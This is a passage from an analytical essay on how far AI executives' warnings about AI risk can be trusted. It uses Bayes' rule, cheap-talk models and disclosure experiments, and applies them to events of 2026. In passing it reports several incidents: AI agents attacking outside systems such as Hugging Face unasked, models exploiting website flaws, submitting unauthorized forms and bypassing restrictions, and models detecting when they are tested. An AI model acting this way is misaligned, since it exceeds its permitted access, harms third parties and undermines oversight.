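Five of the seven authors had a higher adherence score in their later text, and four of those five also became more one-sided. Pichai argued for regulating AI in a 2020 article that leaned slightly against the doctrine, but his 2025 post leaned strongly towards it. Pérez-Urbina thinks the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 helped start a shift from talk of safety to talk of speed. The possible causes he gives include impressive new models, a rush of investment, competition with China and the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. The most extreme scores in both directions also came after the launch.

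The evidence for this shift is weak. Ten of the 14 texts appeared after ChatGPT's launch, so most of the extreme scores would probably have fallen in that period even without a shift. Only Pichai and Khosla wrote one text before the launch and one after it. Altman's score rose sharply between two texts from 2024, which are too close together to show much about a change of belief. Amodei's rose between a speech about limiting AI's dangers and an essay about its benefits, so the change of subject could explain the rise. Pérez-Urbina warns that authors adapt to their audience and that the scores don't measure anyone's beliefs objectively.

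He also did the coding alone, so it isn't clear that another reader would have assigned the same codes. Some of his rules count against an author who may be right. Refuting a criticism raises the adherence score even if the criticism is false, and so does proposing a technical solution, even if it works. He is open about his own position, calling the study "an anti-TSD piece of discourse from a concerned techno-optimist". The study leaves out speeches, podcasts and short posts unless they were published as articles, and it includes nothing by Musk or Demis Hassabis, who had written no qualifying texts. It does show that these leaders don't all write about technology in the same way, so critics should be careful about attributing one philosophy to all of them.

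### Did the belief cause the decision?

A philosophy explains a decision if it predicts what the leader chose better than profit, competition or law does. To test this, a critic has to work out what each explanation would have predicted beforehand and look for where the predictions differ. The best evidence is a choice that leaves the leader worse off in some way and that rivals without the belief don't make. If an investor with no interest in philosophy would have done the same, the decision is very weak evidence of the leader's beliefs, even if the leader defends it in philosophical terms.

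Many decisions can't pass this test because several explanations predict them. Effective altruism would lead Anthropic to emphasise safety, but so would the pursuit of profit. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* reports that this emphasis was helping the company win over big businesses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that Altman and Amodei both defend building AGI quickly by saying that democracies should have it before authoritarian states do. That argument requires no belief in digital immortality. In 2024 a US government commission on China advised Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

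Anthropic's founding in 2021 is a better case for the influence of philosophy, since no law required its founders to leave OpenAI. Profit could explain why they started a company, as researchers often leave to compete with their employers, but they might also have become very rich by staying, as Greg Brockman did. Effective altruism better explains who left, why they cited safety concerns, and why people in the movement backed them. But some of this evidence is the founders' own account of their motives, and an ordinary quarrel about who should run OpenAI could also have made a group of colleagues leave together.

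Effective altruism explains less well why the founders went on to build frontier models. Yudkowsky shares their fear of AI but wants everyone to stop building them. The founders must also have believed, roughly, that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, so it was better for careful people to be among the leaders. That belief is mostly a prediction about competitors, which someone could reject while accepting every principle of effective altruism.

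The TESCREAL thesis is also strongest for the early years of the AGI race. Gebru recalls that more than ten years ago, people who talked about saving the world from superintelligence were on the fringe, and many AI researchers laughed at them. When there was little money in AGI, belief explained well why anyone pursued it. Now that AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, profit and rivalry could keep the race going even if every leader stopped believing in the singularity.

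A later policy decision gives less support to the idea that philosophy explains what the leaders do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Of the 19 people on Pérez-Urbina's list, 18 didn't sign. He takes this as a sign that they disagreed with the widespread concern about safety. But Amodei was one of the 18, and eight months later he gave the speech that scored strongly against the doctrine.

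Altman, Amodei and Andreessen have very different views about AI's dangers, yet none of them signed the letter calling for a pause. Competition predicts this better than their philosophies do, since all three had a company or an investment that a pause might have hurt. But not signing is weak evidence of motive, because a person can share the letter's concerns and think its proposal wouldn't work.

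Musk signed the call for a pause, and Altman did not. Someone who took longtermism seriously might well have signed, but Musk was also setting up xAI at the time and had no frontier model of his own, so a pause would have given him a chance to catch up. Altman's signature would have been much better evidence of a sincere belief, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month and a pause would have put its lead at risk.

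## How much should a statement count when the speaker stands to gain?

Sam Altman did not sign the 2023 call for a pause, but in September 2026 he backed Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei's call too. Investors expected both Anthropic and OpenAI to go public soon, and both companies wanted a say in any new rules. Listeners therefore had to decide how much a warning about AI's dangers should change their minds when the people giving it might profit from being believed.

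### The warnings of September 2026

The month's warnings began with researchers. On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He thought no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.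 Hubinger put the chance that AI could cause human extinction at more than 10 percent.

Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action, when the House had only four working days left before the election. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists their proposals, including a special session, a select committee and a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

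That weekend, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Also, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

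He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and said Anthropic would start doing so immediately. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 and gave safety as the reason (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

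President Trump called AI safety fears a hoax on 14 September. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he blamed a "sick conspiracy" and compared the warnings to the investigation of his links with Russia. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*).

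### What the companies might gain

Industry leaders have asked for regulation before, though seldom for rules that would ruin their businesses. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to win smokers away from Marlboro, the leading brand. Many anti-smoking groups also supported the law.

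Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, accepts that Amodei is sincere but warns of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing that Amodei wants governments to require. He adds that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

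Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators, and it would hold whatever Amodei's motives were. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn as much, the money is likely to come from people invested in Anthropic's success. Karpf compares them to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Amodei does ask governments to require the same of other companies, which partly answers this objection, but a legal duty wouldn't by itself settle who pays the evaluators.

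Wimbish and Dayen see the beginnings of a cartel in reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were setting up an organisation to write standards for themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. He also writes that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel would want that, but so would a company that really feared its models, since it could lose customers by slowing down alone.

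According to the marketing explanation, AI companies warn that their product could end humanity because this makes it sound powerful enough to invest in. Analysts and former officials gave a version of this explanation in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. They thought the companies had used Coxon's post to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital. But talk of extinction may also frighten investors, because strict rules would reduce the companies' revenue. Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's listing would also be odd if he were using fear to sell shares, although it would make sense if the company's finances weren't ready.

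Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI to kill people in war. Even sincere warnings could have this effect. Her complaint applies to some of the warnings better than others. The AP's report also lists uncontrolled hacking as a neglected subject, but a hacking incident was one of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down. Military AI, however, isn't among the dangers he lists at the start of his essay.

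David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the election and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Asked about motives, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's answer makes it unlikely that its support for regulation began as publicity for a share sale, but the company might have wanted favourable rules all along. OpenAI's pause is better evidence of concern because delay is expensive, but only if outsiders can confirm how long it lasted and what it covered.

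Some of these suspicions conflict. If the companies want to excite investors about rapid progress, slowing down works against that aim. If they want to save money, a slowdown helps, but announcing one might worry the investors they need. A large company could have both motives at once. But a critic who can find a selfish reason whether executives warn, reassure or stay silent will never learn anything from what they say.

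The people who dismissed the warnings had interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Basu writes that Trump sees the AI boom as his own achievement. When Trump phoned a technology conference to say that robots would not take over, he was speaking to Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

### How far a suspect warning should change a belief

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

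odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the probability of hearing it if the danger is not real. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a new model is seriously dangerous, and then the head of the company warns her about it. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance he would warn her if the danger were real. All these numbers are invented, and the table shows how her conclusion depends on how likely she thinks he would be to warn her if the model were safe.

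| Chance he would warn her even if the model were safe | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the warning | Her new belief that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |

In the top row, he has little to gain from a false alarm, so his warning more than triples her estimate. In the bottom row, he would give the same speech whatever his tests had found, so it should not change her estimate.

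However selfish she thinks he is, his motive alone gives her no reason to go below 20 percent. She would have reason to do so only if the warning were more likely when the model was safe than when it was dangerous. If she put the probability of a warning about a safe model at 0.9, her belief would fall to about 18 percent. Warnings could follow this pattern if, for example, companies with dangerous models kept quiet for fear of lawsuits while companies with harmless ones boasted, but she would need evidence that companies behave this way. Trump concluded from the executives' supposed motives that the danger was a hoax, which doesn't follow even if he is right about their motives.

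She also keeps her other evidence when she gives the warning no weight. If she had already reached 60 percent after reading about the attack on Hugging Face, she would stay at 60 after hearing an executive's worthless warning.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If a chip seller would call AI safe whether or not it was, his saying so should not change a listener's belief about its safety.

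Bayes' rule also quantifies Goldman's point about experts who follow one another. Two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply her odds by 4 and raise her belief from 20 to 50 percent. But if Altman would have endorsed Amodei's warning regardless of what he knew, his endorsement adds nothing, and her belief should stay at the 33 percent it reached after Amodei's warning alone.

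### What Coxon's resignation adds

Coxon gave up shares to speak. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, or become his to keep. Someone trying to profit from a higher share price would have had good reason to wait those two months. Economists call an act like this a costly signal, because an insincere person is less likely to accept the loss. Coxon's written assurance that his post was "not a marketing stunt" is much weaker evidence of sincerity, since someone carrying out a stunt would write the same thing.

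Coxon said he could no longer gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, but he still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. His three years of research include his time at both companies, so he spent much less time at Anthropic than Fortune's headline suggests.

The resignation is good evidence that Coxon believes what he wrote. He is also in a good position to know what his colleagues believe, and Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed that they share his fear. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan deserves extra weight because it could embarrass his employer. None of this settles whether AI will kill everyone. Coxon told Mills that models can now detect when people are testing them, which makes them harder to monitor. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that competition would make companies cut corners.

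Sincerity can raise the likelihood ratio only so far. Suppose the senator is now certain that Coxon means it. She thinks 60 percent of researchers in his job would become this alarmed if the danger were real, and that 20 percent would even if it weren't, because people who already fear AI tend to apply to Anthropic. The likelihood ratio is 3, so her belief that the danger is real rises from 20 to 43 percent. Further sacrifice by Coxon couldn't raise it higher, because her remaining doubt is about whether he is right.

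She should also consider how she heard of him. Suppose 1,000 researchers work at the leading companies, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of resigning publicly in alarm during the year if the danger is real, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if it isn't. If she had picked one researcher in advance and that person had resigned, the likelihood ratio would be 5, and her belief would rise to 56 percent. But she would hear on social media about whoever resigned. The chance of at least one resignation is 99 percent if the danger is real and 63 percent if it isn't, so learning only that somebody quit should raise her belief to about 28 percent. She would learn more from the number of people who resign and the evidence they bring with them.

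### When talk costs nothing

Most of what executives say requires far less sacrifice than Coxon's resignation did. Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for regulation when the president opposed it and Congress was about to leave to campaign. An executive who expects no law to pass risks little by asking for one. Admitting outside evaluators or stopping a training run requires a greater sacrifice.

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that cost nothing to make and that the hearer can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a hearer can learn from them. In a standard example from their paper, the truth is a number *θ* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The speaker knows *θ* and the hearer doesn't. After hearing a message, the hearer chooses an action *a*, and each of them loses more the further *a* is from what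 they want:

- hearer's loss = (*a* − *θ*)²
- speaker's loss = (*a* − *θ* − *b*)²

Here *θ* could be how dangerous a model is, and *a* could be how strictly a senator regulates it. She wants the rules to match the danger. The executive wants them stricter than that by *b*, his bias, perhaps because strict rules would hurt his smaller rivals more than him.

If the senator took every number literally, the executive would report a danger slightly above the truth. She would learn to subtract the difference, and he would add more, so exact honesty can't last. But he can still truthfully tell her which of a few broad ranges the danger falls in. She then regulates for the middle of that range, and he doesn't gain by naming a different one.

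This works only if he is indifferent between two neighbouring messages whenever the truth lies exactly on the boundary between them. Because he wants stricter rules, the boundary has to be closer to the middle of the lower range than to the middle of the upper one. The algebra makes each range wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has width *w*, their widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *w* has to be positive, the most informative arrangement uses the largest *N* for which

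2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With a bias of 0.05, three ranges give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so *N* is 3, with boundaries at about 0.13 and 0.47. The executive can say, in effect, that the danger is low, moderate or high, and the senator responds by setting the rules at about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73.

Those three messages remove about 81 percent of her average squared error, so a slightly biased adviser is still very useful. With a bias of 0.2, there are only two ranges, divided at 0.1, and the reduction falls to 27 percent. At a bias of 0.25 or above, she learns nothing from him.

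The ranges also get wider in the direction of the executive's bias. An executive who wants stricter rules than the senator does is vaguest when he warns that the danger is high, because "high" covers everything from 0.47 to 1. If he says the danger is low, she learns that it is below 0.13. The pattern reverses for an executive who wants looser rules, so his warnings are his most precise statements. How she interprets Amodei's statements therefore depends on whether she thinks he wants stricter or looser rules than she does. Karpf expects him to favour rules that help Anthropic, which could be stricter than she wants on some points and looser on others.

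The model assumes the listener knows the size and direction of the executive's bias, but in practice people argue about both. The model also always allows a worse outcome, in which she ignores everything the executive says and he has no reason to say anything informative.

### Asking two interested people

The senator could consult a second expert. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended Crawford and Sobel's model to two experts who both know the truth and speak one after the other. If both lean the same way, hearing both helps her no more than hearing only the less biased one. If they lean in opposite directions, hearing both always helps, and letting them answer each other can reveal the whole truth as long as neither is too extreme.

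Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) reaches a more hopeful result for decisions with several parts. Suppose a senator must decide both how strict testing should be and how much relief small developers should get. One lobbyist agrees with her about relief but wants stricter tests. Another agrees with her about tests but wants more relief. She can ask each lobbyist about the part on which he agrees with her, since he has no reason to mislead her there. She can learn the full truth even if both are strongly biased, provided that both are fully informed and their biases point neither in the same direction nor in opposite directions.

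If Amodei and Altman want similar rules, these results make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Huang's interests are different, but he doesn't know what Anthropic's unreleased models can do, so he can't serve as the second expert. Amodei and Altman are more useful as witnesses about each other. Amodei had good reason to describe OpenAI's failure with Hugging Face in detail, and he did, though he added that similar, less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic. Rivals stop checking each other if they reach an understanding, and OpenAI representatives told reporters that they had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

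### Why announcing a conflict of interest may not help

Disclosure seems the obvious remedy when a speaker has something to gain, since people who know what Amodei's shares are worth can discount what he says. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students acting as "estimators" saw jars of coins briefly from a distance, guessed how much money was in them, and earned more for accurate guesses. Other students, the "advisers", examined the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value.

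The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimators guessed accurately. They paid the rest more when the estimators guessed high, which gave those advisers a conflict of interest. Only some of the estimators with conflicted advisers learned how their advisers were paid.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
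| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict. Their guesses were $6.02 below the advice on average, compared with $3.35 when they didn't know. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, which more than offset the extra $2.67 discount. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more.

Cain and his colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate, since they had given fair warning, and also gave them a reason to, since they expected estimators to discount their advice. Estimators had trouble ignoring a number once they had seen it. A reader who distrusts Hubinger may likewise cut his estimate of more than 10 percent to 5 percent, when she would have said 1 percent if she hadn't seen a figure.

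Later studies disagree about how general the problem is. The same three researchers found it again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), using estimates of house prices. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters gave their result in the title of a 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and their advice improved.

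An AI executive has more to lose by exaggerating than a student in a coin-jar experiment, because reporters and rivals can contradict him and he will have to face the same senators again. But a founder whose fortune is mostly shares in his own company can't easily avoid a conflict of interest. Publishing the value of those shares is worthwhile because it shows journalists where to look, but listeners still won't know how much to discount his claims.

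### Did the industry invent the fear of extinction?

Some critics go further and say the technology industry created the fear of extinction. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely tested this claim by compiling what the heads of the largest technology companies had said about the risk. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms at the time, and their leaders should have been spreading the fear if it served the industry.

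Most did the opposite. Of the current heads of these giants, only Musk had said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. But Google's Sundar Pichai accepted that humanity could at some point lose control of the technology. The other executives who spoke openly of extinction ran the specialised laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

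Lovely's evidence counts heavily against an industry-wide scheme, but much less against the idea that a few laboratories use the fear for their own purposes. A young laboratory with one product and huge bills has more reason to persuade people that AI is immensely powerful than Microsoft does, since Microsoft can sell office software without doing so.

The timing is evidence against even this narrower version. If the warnings had been mainly a way to raise capital, they should have increased as OpenAI grew and needed far more money. Instead, Altman warned less. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. A sceptic could answer that he was about to recruit researchers who shared that fear. But in November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The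 Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. Amodei's hopeful *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared the same year.

By September 2026 the main division had hardly changed. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were calling for restraint. Huang, who had said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, was on a stage in Los Angeles while Trump told the audience by speakerphone that the takeover was a hoax. Altman had started warning again while investors were waiting for his company's shares, which fits the marketing explanation. But his company's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks earlier, so sincere alarm would also explain his warnings.

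*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief, set out principles for legislation in November, the month his company listed its shares. If the listing was the main reason for his warnings, they should fade now that he has sold the shares to the public, though he may still want particular rules.

A listener who ignores all these executives can still hear the warning from Yoshua Bengio, who doesn't run an AI company. He helped invent modern AI and is one of the most cited scientists alive.

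## Do leaders' public statements match what their companies do?

Listeners who can't tell how much self-interest has shaped a leader's statements can compare them with what the company does. If the two don't match, the leader may have changed their mind, the facts may have changed, or the leader may never have meant the statements. The order of events often helps show which explanation is right, but people who accuse executives of hypocrisy sometimes get that order wrong.

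### Altman on licensing

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and withdraw the licence from any company that broke its safety rules. Eight days later, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which the EU was still drafting. He dropped the threat two days later. In June, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in private. The act would put strict duties on high-risk AI systems, and OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, its general-purpose language model, wasn't high-risk in itself.

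OpenAI sent its paper to the European officials in September 2022, before it had released ChatGPT and eight months before the Senate hearing, though critics often describe the company as asking for regulation in Washington and then fighting it in Brussels. The company told Time that policymakers had asked for its views. Altman could sincerely have become more worried in those eight months. That doesn't explain the threat to leave Europe, which came after the hearing, but someone can want licences for a few very powerful models and still object to a law that covers many weaker ones.

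Altman's testimony of 8 May 2025 is a clearer reversal. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, asked how much a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would harm America's chances in the AI race, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's wording made it easy to agree, since few witnesses would defend a heavy-handed rule. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman's original reason for licensing had become stronger, because the models of 2025 were much more capable than those that had worried him in 2023.

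DeepSeek had also shown in January 2025 that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models, and the new president opposed regulation. Altman could have changed his mind because he feared losing to China, but he would have given the same testimony if he wanted to please the people in power. He changed position again in September 2026, when he backed slower development while Trump was calling safety fears a hoax, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

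### Musk's pause and Zuckerberg's open models

Elon Musk seems to have kept to the terms of the pause letter he signed in March 2023, even though he announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. xAI released its first model, Grok-1, in November, more than seven months after the letter, and ranked it below GPT-4.

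Musk acted against the purpose of the letter he signed, which was to slow the AI race. When he launched xAI, he said he would pause the development of advanced AI if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it well. Anthropic's founders entered the race for a similar reason. But Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, so he can't have been responding to the letter's failure, and at best he expected it to fail when he signed it.

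Mark Zuckerberg's change was smaller. His July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, argued that letting anyone download Meta's models was good for the company and safer for the world. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Many people took this as a retreat. Meta replied that its position was unchanged and that it had never released everything it built.

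In a podcast interview in April 2024, before he wrote his essay that year, Zuckerberg said Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their abilities changed so much that doing so became irresponsible. He therefore broke no promise by becoming more cautious in 2025. It is harder to judge whether he is applying this exception honestly. His 2024 essay also said that Meta could afford openness because it didn't make its money by selling access to models. If Meta starts selling access, it will have a commercial reason to close its models, and he could still describe the decision as a matter of safety.

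### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's position on state laws is easier to check, because the company published its policy in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 and somebody later leaked the bill it was showing to Congress. When the policy came out, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that people would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance, but in October the loudest critics complained that its bill was too weak.

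Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main thresholds, and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) examines the rest. The table compares the draft with the June policy.

| Subject | Published policy, June 2026 | Leaked draft, October 2026 |
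|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework | Overrides the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
| Blocking a model | The government can block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe, with safeguards against misuse of this power | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
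| Outside evaluators | Qualified and independent, with standards from government and industry | Evaluators certify themselves, and the department can't set standards for them |

Under the draft, the court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July, but better on company security and on AI systems that escape their developers' control.

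Anthropic's explanation of its draft bill changed within days. A spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and that Congress should act on them. The company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then posted a longer reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the section on state laws didn't match the company's intentions well enough and that Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear, for instance, that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

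Cimino defended more of the draft than he gave up. He said the damage threshold came straight from California law, which is a fair answer to anyone who supported that law, though he accepted that it might need reconsidering. He also argued that the power to stop a model is large enough to need a court's check. The June policy had asked for safeguards too, so this part of the draft weakens the policy more than it contradicts it. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, replied that courts can weigh harms against benefits for ordinary workplace dangers, but that a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. He thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

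Dario Amodei gave the third explanation on 7 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he hadn't read the draft. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, and that his team had gone beyond its task by producing what looked like a complete bill. He also said that the draft's language on overriding state laws was too broad, but that Anthropic's position had never changed.

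Amodei's account fits poorly with the spokesperson's. If the team went too far, the draft didn't faithfully represent the framework, and the company shouldn't have defended it. Both may have been sincere, since Amodei wasn't following the details, but then his essays are a less reliable guide to what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for than many readers would assume. On state laws, Anthropic's private request contradicted its public policy, as the company has more or less admitted. It is unclear whether the contradiction was deliberate. Hashim thinks that Anthropic's business interests prevailed, and that the company was also trying to protect itself because the administration had already targeted it.

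Amodei did make his next promise easy to check. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese report that includes a translation of his post, lists five things he says Anthropic will support in legislation:

- internal risk assessments;
- compulsory tests and audits;
- outside evaluators with the same access as employees;
- waiting periods to slow AI systems' improvement of their successors;
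- delaying or blocking a model that poses a serious risk.

He also says federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. One early test is a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and the other big companies disagree about it.

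### The incidents on government websites

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always put a lot of effort into informing the public about AI's risks. Later that month, according to the administration, he said nothing to Trump about the incidents on government websites, which Anthropic disclosed only in October.

IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic rated the incidents as less severe than earlier ones and restricted its models' internet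 access during some testing.

Anthropic says it finished its reviews first. That is a reasonable explanation for delaying a public report, because early accounts of an incident are often wrong. It is a weaker reason for not warning the agencies, which could have started fixing their websites in the meantime. How serious the delay was depends on when the company first understood what had happened.

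Amodei's claim about informing the public may still be true despite the delay, since Anthropic published embarrassing facts that outsiders might never have discovered. But it also chose when to publish them, and officials who had recently met its chief executive would naturally feel misled. Listeners can reasonably expect Anthropic to disclose its failures eventually, but its silence in a given week doesn't mean that nothing has gone wrong.

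The administration changed course too. On 9 October, less than a month after Trump called AI safety fears a hoax, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House was imposing a reporting requirement on AI companies because of Anthropic's disclosure. New facts explain this reversal well, and a critic who excuses a president for that reason should excuse an executive when the evidence is as good.

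### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman made public some documents that the founders had never expected outsiders to read. Musk accused them of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had donated to support. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that a jury rejected his $150 billion suit in May 2026. The jury ruled only on Musk's legal claim, so the verdict doesn't establish whether each founder had always been candid with the public.

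The private views of OpenAI's founders on openness differed from their public statements almost from the start. When they announced OpenAI in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. About three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his fellow founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He explained that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup", which makes it hard for him to complain that OpenAI deceived him about this. But the public had no way of knowing that the founders already saw the openness as temporary.

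The leaders' private writings about money are less consistent. In September 2017, during an argument over who would control a possible for-profit company, Altman wrote that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November, Greg Brockman wrote in his diary that the founders couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched to a for-profit three months later, "it was a lie". OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The company says Musk's lawyers quoted the diary selectively, and it published emails showing that Musk himself had wanted to control a for-profit OpenAI.

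A diary is good evidence of what its writer was thinking, because the writer isn't trying to persuade anyone. But people also use diaries to consider things they later decide against, and Brockman's entry could show that he was trying not to lie. Lawyers on both sides chose which pages to publicise. Still, the documents give listeners a reason to ask for more than a general assurance when an OpenAI founder says what the company is committed to.

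### Counting OpenAI's words

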